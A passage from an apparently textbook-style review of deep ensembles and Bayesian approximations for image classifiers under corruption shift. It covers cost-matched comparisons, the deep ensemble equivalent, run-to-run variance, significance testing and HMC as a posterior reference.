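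The study found that ensembles follow the same trend as single networks on shifted data. This finding comes from a broader test of 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs, 78 ImageNet networks, and ensembles of four networks. When the researchers fitted separate lines for accuracy to the ensembles and the single networks, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also showed no sign of extra robustness in NLL or Brier score. The same was true of ensembles that mixed different designs, and of MC dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO.

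In the same study, ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each member's predictions were also less certain on those images. Among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. Once average uncertainty is known, disagreement may therefore be less useful than it seems for detecting unfamiliar images.

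These results do not show that a large network needs less compute or memory, because the researchers matched the two models only by score. Most of the detailed analysis also concerns newly collected photographs, with less attention to noise, blur and fog.

#### Replies in favour of ensembles

The 2022 researchers still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network. They note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and cite Kondratyuk and colleagues on when several small networks are more efficient than one large one. Anyone with a working training procedure can run it again with a new seed, whereas a larger network may need a new design and new settings.

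The 2019 and 2022 results are compatible, because adding filters to a single network may not be enough for it to match an ensemble on clean images.

Ensembles also have practical advantages. Separate machines can train and run the members, exchanging data only to average the probabilities. A user can stop training after any number of members and use those already trained, while a larger network is useful only once its training is complete. If the budget allows, a user who finds a better large network can also train several copies of it as an ensemble.

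### Splitting one network into several

A researcher can divide a fixed number of weights among several smaller networks instead of adding full-size ones. For example, four half-width convolutional networks have about as many weights as one full-width network and need about as many operations.

The split is worthwhile if averaging improves the score more than the reduction in width worsens it. Suppose the full-width network has a Brier score of 0.40, and each half-width network scores 0.44 with a variance $V$ of 0.10. Averaging four of them improves their score by 0.075, to 0.365, which is better than the full-width network's score. If the half-width networks scored 0.50 instead, the ensemble would score 0.425 and the full-width network would be better.

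Two methods build such ensembles inside one network:

- **Packed-Ensembles** divide the layers into separate groups that act as small members. A setting $\alpha$ controls their width. With $M$ members, the total number of weights is about $\alpha^2 P / M$. For four members, $\alpha = 2$ gives the same total as one ordinary network, and $\alpha = 4$ the same total as a deep ensemble.
- **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several images at once. At prediction, the user supplies several copies of the same image and averages the outputs, all in one pass.

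Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, compared both with a deep ensemble of three Vision Transformers. They repeated the whole training process for each member of the deep ensemble, including pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The results on clean ImageNet images were:

| Method | Accuracy | Brier | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.7% | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
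| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble, temperature-scaled | 82.2% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 79.2% | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The deep ensemble had the best accuracy, Brier score and NLL, but it used three times the resources of a single network. Neither of the methods that used fewer resources than the ensemble improved on the single network.

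Lafage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled every pixel of synthetic driving scenes with a U-Net, a network for dividing images into regions. The average overlap with the true regions was 71.6% for a single network, 71.9% for Packed-Ensembles and 74.9% for a deep ensemble of four networks. Packed-Ensembles had a quarter of the deep ensemble's weights, and its NLL was slightly worse than the single network's (0.19 against 0.18). Splitting the weights therefore made little difference here, while training four full networks clearly helped.

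These 2025 experiments are a useful check on the claim that an ensemble's benefits require almost no extra compute or memory. But they did not include a single network as large as the deep ensemble, so we don't know how one would have compared. Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical in a small network, which also suggests that sharing weights can remove much of the benefit.

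Wenzel and colleagues controlled well for size when they tested their *hyper-batch ensemble*, which extends BatchEnsemble by giving the members different settings. It has about twice as many parameters as BatchEnsemble, and on CIFAR-100 it took 2.16 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 1.10 for BatchEnsemble. In tests with small networks, they therefore also compared it with a pair of BatchEnsembles that together had the same number of parameters. The hyper-batch ensemble did as well or better, so its improvement in those tests was not simply due to its size.

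### The deep ensemble equivalent

A difference of 0.05 in Brier score is hard to interpret by itself. Ashukha and colleagues proposed expressing a method's score as the size of the deep ensemble that would achieve it. For a score $L$ where lower is better, this *deep ensemble equivalent* is

$$\text{DEE} = \min\{M \ge 1 : L_{\text{ensemble}}(M) \le L_{\text{method}}\}$$

The equivalent number of ensemble members can be fractional because it is interpolated between whole numbers. A method equivalent to 2.5 members performs about as well as an ensemble of two or three networks.

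The 2019 results for corrupted CIFAR-10 provide an example. The median Brier score was 0.425 for one network and 0.299 for ten. If the medians follow the rule for average scores, $V$ is $(0.425 - 0.299)/0.9 = 0.14$, and the ensemble's score with $M$ members is

$$B(M) \approx 0.285 + \frac{0.14}{M}$$

MC dropout scored 0.349, so its equivalent is $0.14/(0.349 - 0.285)$, or about 2.2 members. The same calculation for the other methods and for the upper quartile gives:

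| Method | Equivalent, median | Equivalent, upper quartile | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1.3 | 1.7 | $1T$ | $1F$ |
| MC dropout | 2.2 | 2.4 | $1T$ | $128F$ |
| Mean-field VI | 1.8 | 3.8 | $1T$ to $2T$ | $128F$ |

Dropout therefore saved the training of roughly one extra network but needed many more passes per image. VI replaced more extra networks under severe corruption, although part of this benefit may come from the changes to its network. On ImageNet, dropout did worse than one plain network, so it did not replace any extra networks.

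The number of independent networks that a method matches also depends on the architecture. With a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images, Wenzel and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.811 for one network, 0.661 for an ensemble of four and 0.690 for a four-member BatchEnsemble. If NLL falls with ensemble size in roughly the same way as the Brier score, BatchEnsemble performed like about 2.5 independent networks. With the much smaller ResNet-20, BatchEnsemble's NLL of 1.235 was worse than the single network's 1.178. A small network may not have enough capacity for several useful members.

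#### Limits of the measure

The deep ensemble equivalent becomes unstable where the ensemble's curve is nearly flat. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the 2022 SNGP study reported an NLL of 1.042 for one plain network, 0.768 for an ensemble of ten and 0.745 ± 0.026 for a single SNGP. Extending the curve in the same way gives SNGP an equivalent of about 41 networks. But at the upper end of SNGP's NLL range the equivalent is about 9, and at the lower end no ensemble of plain networks would be large enough. In such a case, it is better to report only that the equivalent is probably around ten or more.

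Some of those extra "members" may also give no more benefit than a well-chosen temperature would, since apparently only SNGP had a fitted correction to its confidence.

ECE is a poor basis for the measure because it does not always fall as an ensemble grows. In the 2025 test with Vision Transformers, ECE rose from 0.01 for one network to 0.03 for the unscaled ensemble of three.

### Curves of score against cost

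A comparison at a single budget can easily miss that a different method does better at another. To avoid this, the researcher can vary the number of ensemble members, forward passes or posterior draws and plot a proper score for each method against the compute or memory used.

For the 2019 results, the estimated curve for the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 is:

| Members | Training | Prediction | Estimated median Brier |
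|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1T$ | $1F$ | 0.425 |
| 2 | $2T$ | $2F$ | 0.355 |
| 3 | $3T$ | $3F$ | 0.332 |
| 5 | $5T$ | $5F$ | 0.313 |
| 10 | $10T$ | $10F$ | 0.299 |

MC dropout scores 0.349, between the two-member and three-member ensembles. Dropout is the better choice with a training budget of $1T$, but with $3T$ the ensemble scores better and needs only three passes per image. Comparing dropout with only the ten-member ensemble would not show how little extra training an ensemble needs to beat dropout.

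The choice of horizontal axis matters just as much. Wilson and Izmailov plotted NLL against the number of independently trained networks. MultiSWAG did particularly well with few networks, and under severe corruption it kept a clear lead even with many. But its first point uses one trained network and 20 draws, while the deep ensemble's first point uses a single network and one pass. If the axis showed prediction compute instead, MultiSWAG's first point would be at $20F$, to the right of a ten-member ensemble at $10F$.

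A researcher should therefore plot the scores twice, once against training compute and once against prediction compute. If one method scores better without using more of either, and needs no more memory, it is the better choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on which resource is scarce. The curves also show whether a method is still improving at the largest budget tested, which a comparison at a single budget cannot show.

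### Spending the budget on a combination

Deep ensembles do not have to compete with the other methods, because their members can be any kind of network. With enough computation to train and run ten networks, the useful question is which ten to use. The 2022 SNGP study compared ten plain networks with ten SNGP networks on corrupted images:

| Test | Members | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
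| CIFAR-10-C | Ten plain networks | 80.4% | 0.092 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Ten SNGPs | 81.1% | 0.042 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ten plain networks | 57.6% | 0.146 | 2.078 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ten SNGPs | 58.2% | 0.064 | 1.752 |
| ImageNet-C | Ten plain networks | 44.9% | 0.047 | 2.82 |
| ImageNet-C | Ten SNGPs | 44.9% | 0.050 | 2.77 |

The SNGP ensemble had a much better NLL than the plain ensemble on both CIFAR tests and a slightly better one on ImageNet-C. The two ensembles took about the same compute to train and run, so using more networks cannot explain the difference. Part of it may come from SNGP's fitted confidence correction, which the plain ensemble apparently lacked.

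On corrupted CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process layer again accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Ten networks with this layer but without spectral normalisation had an ECE of 0.041, almost the same as that of the full SNGP ensemble.

Better training can sometimes replace extra ensemble members. On corrupted CIFAR-10, a single plain network trained with AugMix had better accuracy and ECE than the ensemble of ten SNGPs while using about a tenth of the compute, although AugMix's distortions may resemble some of the test corruptions. Researchers therefore learn little about the best use of $10T$ from an ensemble's score unless they have also tried improving its members.

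## Independent runs and the reporting of variance

Training the same method twice on the same images produces different scores, so part of any gap between two methods may be luck. To judge how much, a comparison needs several complete runs of each method and a measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

### What varies between runs

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured where this variation comes from. They studied five tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification, and changed one source of randomness at a time while holding the others fixed.

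| Source | What differs between two runs |
|---|---|
| Training sample | The photographs that the network trains on |
| Initial weights | The random numbers at the start of training |
| Data order | The sequence of the photographs and their grouping into mini-batches |
| Augmentation | The random crops and mirror images |
| Dropout masks | The units that are off at each training step |
| Tuning | The settings that the search tries and selects |
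| Hardware and software | Small numerical differences between processors, drivers and library versions |

The choice of training sample caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search caused, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights. For one task, the results varied even when every seed was the same.

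CIFAR-10 experiments normally use the same 50,000 training photographs in every run, so their error bars show the variation between seeds but leave out the largest source of variance, which is the choice of training photographs.

The variances from different sources of randomness also do not simply add. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 thousands of times. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.160 percentage points when all the seeds varied and 0.158 when only the initial weights varied. Two long training runs that differed only by a 0.1% change to a single initial weight disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. Fixing some of the seeds therefore does little to make a result more stable.

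Across Jordan's 60,000 runs, which had an average accuracy of 94.42%, the best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst by chance alone. Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that, over 500 seeds, accuracies around 90.5% were as common as those around 91.0%. Keeping the best seed brings almost no benefit. When Jordan split the test photographs into halves, the best quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

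The spread across seeds can be much larger on corrupted images than on clean ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of a method that makes a ResNet-18 more robust to corruption. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on clean ImageNet images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.0 points, although the paper describes the variance as minimal on both. All eight runs beat the ordinary network's 32.9% on ImageNet-C, but the paper gives only one value for that network, so its spread is unknown.

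Jordan found a similar pattern with 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. With the chance variation due to the limited number of test images removed, the standard deviation was 0.03 points on the ordinary validation images and 0.26 points on a collection of sketches. These tests did not include ImageNet-C, but both results suggest that researchers should measure the spread on the corrupted images, since it may be larger there than on clean images.

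### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers often write a result as "0.320 ± 0.016", and the second number can mean three different things. If $K$ runs have scores $L_1, \dots, L_K$ with mean $\bar{L}$, then

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i}(L_i - \bar{L})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar{L} \pm t_{K-1}\,\text{SE}$$

The *standard deviation* $s$ describes how much single runs differ from one another, and settles near a fixed value as $K$ grows. The *standard error* describes how precisely the runs determine the method's mean score, and shrinks as $K$ grows. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that produces an interval containing the true mean in 95% of experiments.

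Five runs with Brier scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34 have a standard deviation of 0.016, a standard error of 0.007 and a 95% confidence interval of ±0.020. The same data look almost three times as precise when a paper reports the standard error instead of the confidence interval.

The multiplier $t_{K-1}$ accounts for the error in estimating $s$ from a few runs. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for very many. Mahfoozi and colleagues used 1.96 with five runs, so their 95% intervals contain the true mean only about 88% of the time. They reported their plain network's accuracy at severity 5 as 50.3% ± 0.8, but the interval should be about ±1.1.

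### What counts as one run of an ensemble

One run of a deep ensemble includes training all its members, so five runs of a five-member ensemble need 25 networks. One run of MC dropout consists of training one new network and running all its forward passes. Repeating only the passes with new masks would understate the variation, because the trained weights would stay the same.

A tempting way to save computation is to train ten networks and form many ensembles of five from them. There are 252 possible sets, but two random sets share $5 \times 5 / 10 = 2.5$ networks on average. If an ensemble's score behaves roughly like an average over its members, the scores of two such sets have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.5. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of a mean over $K$ correlated results:

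$$\text{Var}(\bar{L}) = \frac{v}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho v$$

Here $v$ is the variance of one ensemble's score. The mean score of five independent ensembles has variance $0.2v$, while that of five overlapping ensembles has variance $0.6v$. Drawing more overlapping ensembles can't reduce the variance below $0.5v$, the value for two independent ensembles, which is as many as ten networks can provide.

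Overlapping ensembles have unusually similar scores, so the usual standard error would be too small, by a factor of about 2.4 with five overlapping sets.

Researchers can also safely reuse the 25 members of five independent ensembles as 25 runs of the plain network, with no extra training. The test should then compare each ensemble with the average score of its own members, because the ensemble's score is not independent of theirs.

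The same formula applies to tuning. If all runs use settings from one search, the luck of that search affects them all. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this shortcut with a new search for every run. For 100 runs, the shortcut took 21 hours of computation instead of 1,070. But when they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs estimated a method's average performance no better than about two runs with separate searches. Varying everything except the tuning took no more computation and gave better estimates, equivalent to those from between two and 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task.

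### An example with five seeds

Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 show how to test a difference between methods. Five independent runs of their four-member ensembles would require 20 networks, but the paper does not state whether any ensembles shared members. Its 95% confidence intervals use 2.776, the correct multiplier for five runs.

To test a difference between two methods, one divides it by its standard error:

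$$t = \frac{\bar{L}_A - \bar{L}_B}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}}$$

For accuracy, the standard errors are 0.002/2.776 = 0.0007 for dropout and 0.006/2.776 = 0.0022 for the ensemble. The standard error of the difference is 0.0023, which gives a $t$ of 0.003/0.0023, or about 1.3. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Score | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Difference | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
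| Accuracy | 0.578 ± 0.002 | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.003 | 1.3 |
| NLL | 2.054 ± 0.084 | 1.682 ± 0.045 | 0.372 | 10.8 |
| ECE | 0.251 ± 0.009 | 0.206 ± 0.009 | 0.045 | 9.8 |

With five runs per method, $t$ must exceed a threshold between 2.3 and 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level, depending on how unequal the two spreads are. The $t$ values for the ensemble's advantages in NLL and ECE are far above this. The difference in accuracy is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 points in the ensemble's favour to 0.9 points in dropout's, so we cannot conclude from these data that the two methods are equally accurate.

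A reader who mistook the "±" for a standard error would calculate a $t$ of only 3.9 for NLL. That would not change the conclusion here, but the same mistake could if the difference were smaller.

Confidence intervals often overlap even when the difference is significant, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for the test. If two intervals of equal width from five runs each just touch, $t$ is already 3.9.

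Zamyatin and colleagues write in their summary that deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration on all benchmarks. This holds for clean CIFAR-10 images, where the ensemble's accuracy was 95.2% ± 0.1 and dropout's was 93.6% ± 0.1. At severity 5, the ensemble still had the best calibration, but dropout's average accuracy was slightly higher.

#### BatchEnsemble

The study's main finding concerns BatchEnsemble. At severity 5, it performed much like a single network:

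| Score | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.558 ± 0.008 | 0.547 ± 0.015 | 0.575 ± 0.006 |
| NLL | 2.545 ± 0.142 | 2.357 ± 0.164 | 1.682 ± 0.045 |
| ECE | 0.323 ± 0.014 | 0.308 ± 0.012 | 0.206 ± 0.009 |
| Disagreement between members | – | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.176 ± 0.005 |

BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's, measured by entropy as before, so averaging their predictions could hardly change the result. The method also saved little training time. It took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network, because Zamyatin and colleagues showed every training image to every member.

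Wen and colleagues reported much better results for BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to scale, since the earlier experiments used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. Larger networks might leave BatchEnsemble's members more room to differ. The result is repeatable across five seeds for this ResNet-18, but that does not establish whether it holds for larger networks.

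### Paired comparisons

Two methods can share some of their luck. If both train on the same unusually helpful sample of photographs, both will score well, and the difference between them will be more stable than either score. The variance of the difference is

$$s_{A-B}^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\,s_A s_B$$

A paired test subtracts one method's score from the other's in each run, then tests whether the average difference is zero. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.010 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.006, compared with 0.014 if the scores were uncorrelated. The researcher then needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

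Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing runs even when it may not help, such as when the two methods use different architectures. They give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $s_A + s_B$, but for independent runs it is $\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$, so their formula overstates the benefit of pairing.

Giving two methods the same seed does not guarantee that their results will be correlated. Jordan's experiments suggest that a shared seed may achieve little when the training set is fixed, since even a tiny change at the start of a long training run leads to a different trained network. Pairing runs is more promising when both methods share a new training sample in each run.

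With very few runs, pairing can make the result less precise. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of a recognition system on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, using three seeds for each version. Two versions had accuracies of 85.17% and 85.13%, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.37 points. The paired 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.79 to +1.72 points. An unpaired interval is about half as wide, at roughly ±0.85 points.

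The paired interval is twice as wide partly because the versions happened to do well on different seeds, so subtracting their scores increased the spread. It is also wider because three differences give only a very rough estimate of that spread, which raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30. Researchers should choose between the two tests before seeing the results, since picking the narrower interval afterwards would make false findings more common.

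### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 5% level will show a difference between two equally good methods one time in 20. Seven methods form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{21}$, or 66%. Comparing every pair on three scores at five severities would take 315 tests and produce about 16 false positives on average.

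The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Bouthillier and colleagues mention it as an option but point out that it becomes very strict when there are many methods. It is also stricter than necessary for related tests, such as NLL at severities 4 and 5.

In the results of Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble's NLL at severity 5 was 0.188 lower than the single network's. This gives a $t$ of 2.4, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That would be significant for a single comparison, but four methods and three scores allow 18 comparisons at this severity, so the corrected threshold is 0.28%. BatchEnsemble's advantage does not meet this threshold, but the deep ensemble's NLL advantage over dropout easily does.

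A researcher can avoid much of the correction for multiple comparisons by choosing one main score and a few main comparisons before running the test. The researcher can still report the other results descriptively.

### Resampling by photograph

Several training runs show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the methods again, but not how much they would change with other test photographs. The 950,000 images in CIFAR-10-C are not independent samples for estimating that second kind of variation, because they are 95 corrupted copies of each of 10,000 photographs. If a network mistakes an oddly posed frog for a cat in light fog, it will probably make the same mistake in light snow.

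Suppose that any two copies of a photograph have a correlation of $r$ in whether the network classifies them correctly. The effective number of independent images is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{950{,}000}{1 + 94\,r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the effective number is about 32,500. For a network with 70% accuracy, the standard error is then 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.05 if the images were independent. With perfect correlation, the effective number would be 10,000.

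A *bootstrap* that keeps the copies together gives a suitable interval for the difference between two methods:

1. For each of the 10,000 photographs, average each method's Brier score over all 95 copies.
2. Subtract one method's average from the other's.
3. Draw 10,000 photographs at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
4. Compute the mean difference for the drawn photographs.
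5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This is also a paired comparison, because both methods are tested on the same images. ECE is not an average over images, so the software must recompute the bins for every draw.

An interval from this bootstrap with one trained network per method still leaves out variation between runs. Conversely, with a fixed test set, the spread between runs includes some chance that would average out over more photographs. Jordan gives a way to separate the two. For a large test set of $n$ photographs,

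$$\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 \approx \text{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\bar{\ell}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Var}_{\text{runs}}(\ell_i)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on photograph $i$ and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over the test set. The second term is the variance to expect if each photograph's result varied independently from run to run. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Only about 0.03 points remained as real differences in quality between the networks.

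The derivation works for any loss per photograph, so $\ell_i$ could be the Brier score averaged over the 95 copies. The result is a small difference between two estimated variances, so estimating it well takes many runs.

### The smallest difference that a comparison can detect

Before training anything, researchers can work out how large a difference their planned number of runs is likely to detect. If both methods have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two means over $K$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/K}$. The usual aim is an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. This requires a difference of $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors:

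$$\Delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

Zamyatin and colleagues' results give realistic values of $s$ for severity 5. Converting the intervals for dropout and the ensemble back into standard deviations and averaging their squares gives 0.36 percentage points for accuracy, 0.054 for NLL and 0.007 for ECE.

| Runs per method | Networks for a four-member ensemble | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
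|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.82 points | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.64 points | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.45 points | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.32 points | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.20 points | 0.03 | 0.004 |

The formula is somewhat optimistic for small $K$, because the researchers must also estimate $s$. With five runs, the factor should be about 3.2 instead of 2.8.

Five runs were more than enough to detect the NLL difference of 0.372 between dropout and the ensemble. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points in accuracy would take about 23 runs, or 92 networks for the ensemble alone. The ten runs that Liu and colleagues used for SNGP would still be too few if the spread across runs were similar. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many runs.

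Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging a difference by the probability that one method beats the other in a single run. They require evidence that this probability is above 50% and a result compatible with a probability above 75%. They calculate that, if the true probability is 75%, 29 runs per method keep the chance of missing the difference at 5%. In simulations based on their five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of the meaningful differences and found differences that did not exist in about 10% of cases. With 50 runs, their criterion reduced these rates to about 30% and 5%.

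This criterion also guards against trivial findings. With thousands of runs, a difference of 0.01 points in accuracy could be statistically significant, but few users would choose a method because of it.

### Unstable rankings on small regression datasets

Two studies from April 2026 examined how much rankings and single results can vary. Their main experiments used small networks with two hidden layers to predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, from a few measurements, and neither study tested image classifiers.

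Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on one artificial and four real datasets. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets and trained every method on each. Their main score was the *continuous ranked probability score*, a proper score for predictions of numbers. They then used a Bayesian model of the scores to calculate the probability that MC dropout has a better average than deep ensembles:

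| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

In the table, the comparison on the concrete data remained uncertain at most training-set sizes, even after 50 repetitions. On the energy data, dropout was clearly better with 50 training examples, but ensembles were clearly better with 200. More repetitions would not remove this reversal, because the better method depends on the amount of training data.

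Zhan and colleagues also calculated a detectable difference, but for a different purpose than the formula for $K$ runs. Theirs is the true difference at which one new run of each method would rank the two correctly with 80% probability. For dropout and ensembles on 50 artificial examples, it was 0.021, while the observed difference was 0.015. A new pair of runs would therefore rank the methods correctly only about 72% of the time, even though the 50 repetitions left almost no doubt about which had the better average.

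*A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one result can be from a method's average. It covered six regression datasets, with 50 repetitions for each of nine training sizes between 10 and 2,000 examples. The worst cases on a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul were:

| Method | Training examples | Typical error of one result | Results within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
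| Single network | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 91.4% | 16.4% |
| Mean-field VI | 30 | 18.6% | 55.7% |
| MC dropout | 30 | 16.7% | 65.8% |

The typical error is the root mean square difference from the average, as a percentage of that average. Zhan and colleagues call it single-seed error, but each repetition also used a new training set, so it includes variation from the data as well as from training.

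These extreme values occurred at particular training sizes. With 500 examples, the standard deviation was only about 4% of the average for the single network and 2% for the ensemble. The likely cause is also specific to regression. The single networks and ensemble members also output a variance for each prediction, and the usual loss for training this output can slow the correction of bad predictions. When Zhan and colleagues tried a modified loss on three datasets, the single network's variation shrank much more regularly as training size increased.

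Ordinary image classifiers have no such output. Zhan and colleagues repeated the analysis using the Brier score on four two-class datasets, which contained tables of measurements rather than images, and the peaks at intermediate sizes did not appear. The two studies are good evidence that a single result can mislead when training data are scarce, but researchers cannot use them to determine how many runs CIFAR-10-C requires. That number depends on the spread of each method's scores on the corrupted images, which researchers can estimate from a few pilot runs.

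## What a corruption ranking says about Bayesian inference and real-world shifts

A careful comparison with enough runs can establish that one method had a better Brier score than another on CIFAR-10-C. That result is direct evidence only that the better-scoring method copes well with the tested mixture of corruptions. Showing that it approximates the Bayesian posterior well requires a comparison with the posterior itself, and showing that it will cope well with its users' images requires tests on shifts that were not created with image-editing software.

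### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights from the posterior without assuming that it has a simple shape such as a Gaussian. It treats the current weights $w$ as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape, where a higher posterior density means lower ground. With $f(w) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)$, one iteration goes as follows:

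1. Draw a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the particle's motion in many small steps of size $\Delta$:

$$r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta r, \qquad r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(w)$$

3. Accept the final weights $w'$ and momentum $r'$ with the following probability, and otherwise keep the old weights:

$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big(f(w') - f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r'\rVert^2\big)\Big\}$$

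With infinitely small steps, the exponent would be zero and the sampler would accept every move. Step 3 corrects the error from larger steps. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs a gradient over the whole training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 70,248 steps per sample for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network. On 512 specialised processors, each sample took about an hour. The researchers propose HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and consider it impractical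 for most other purposes.

HMC is also an approximation. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the two amounts were close enough to suggest that the chains had converged to similar predictions. For some weights, the two amounts were far apart, so the chains had not explored the same parts of weight space. One chain and the average of the other two chose the same class for 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones. Seligmann and colleagues mention that, for this reason, critics doubt whether the samples represent the true posterior.

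### The reference does poorly on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on the same 40,960 photographs without augmentation and tested them on the 16 corruption types of the 2019 comparison, at all severities. The table also includes two samplers that work with mini-batches and need less computation than HMC. SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) adds noise to the updates of ordinary training, and cyclical SGHMC adds momentum and a learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts. Agreement is the share of corrupted images for which a method chose the same class as HMC.

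| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (between chains) |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field VI | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

HMC and cyclical SGHMC tied for the highest accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, HMC's accuracy fell by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the single network and 11.5 for the ensemble. Cyclical SGHMC agreed with HMC, the reference, more often than SGLD did but was less accurate on corrupted images, so in this experiment a closer match to the reference did not bring greater robustness.

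Despite its weakness on corrupted images, HMC was better than the ensemble at detecting images of unknown classes. The probability that a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a photograph of a house number was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble.

### Weights that the training images leave free

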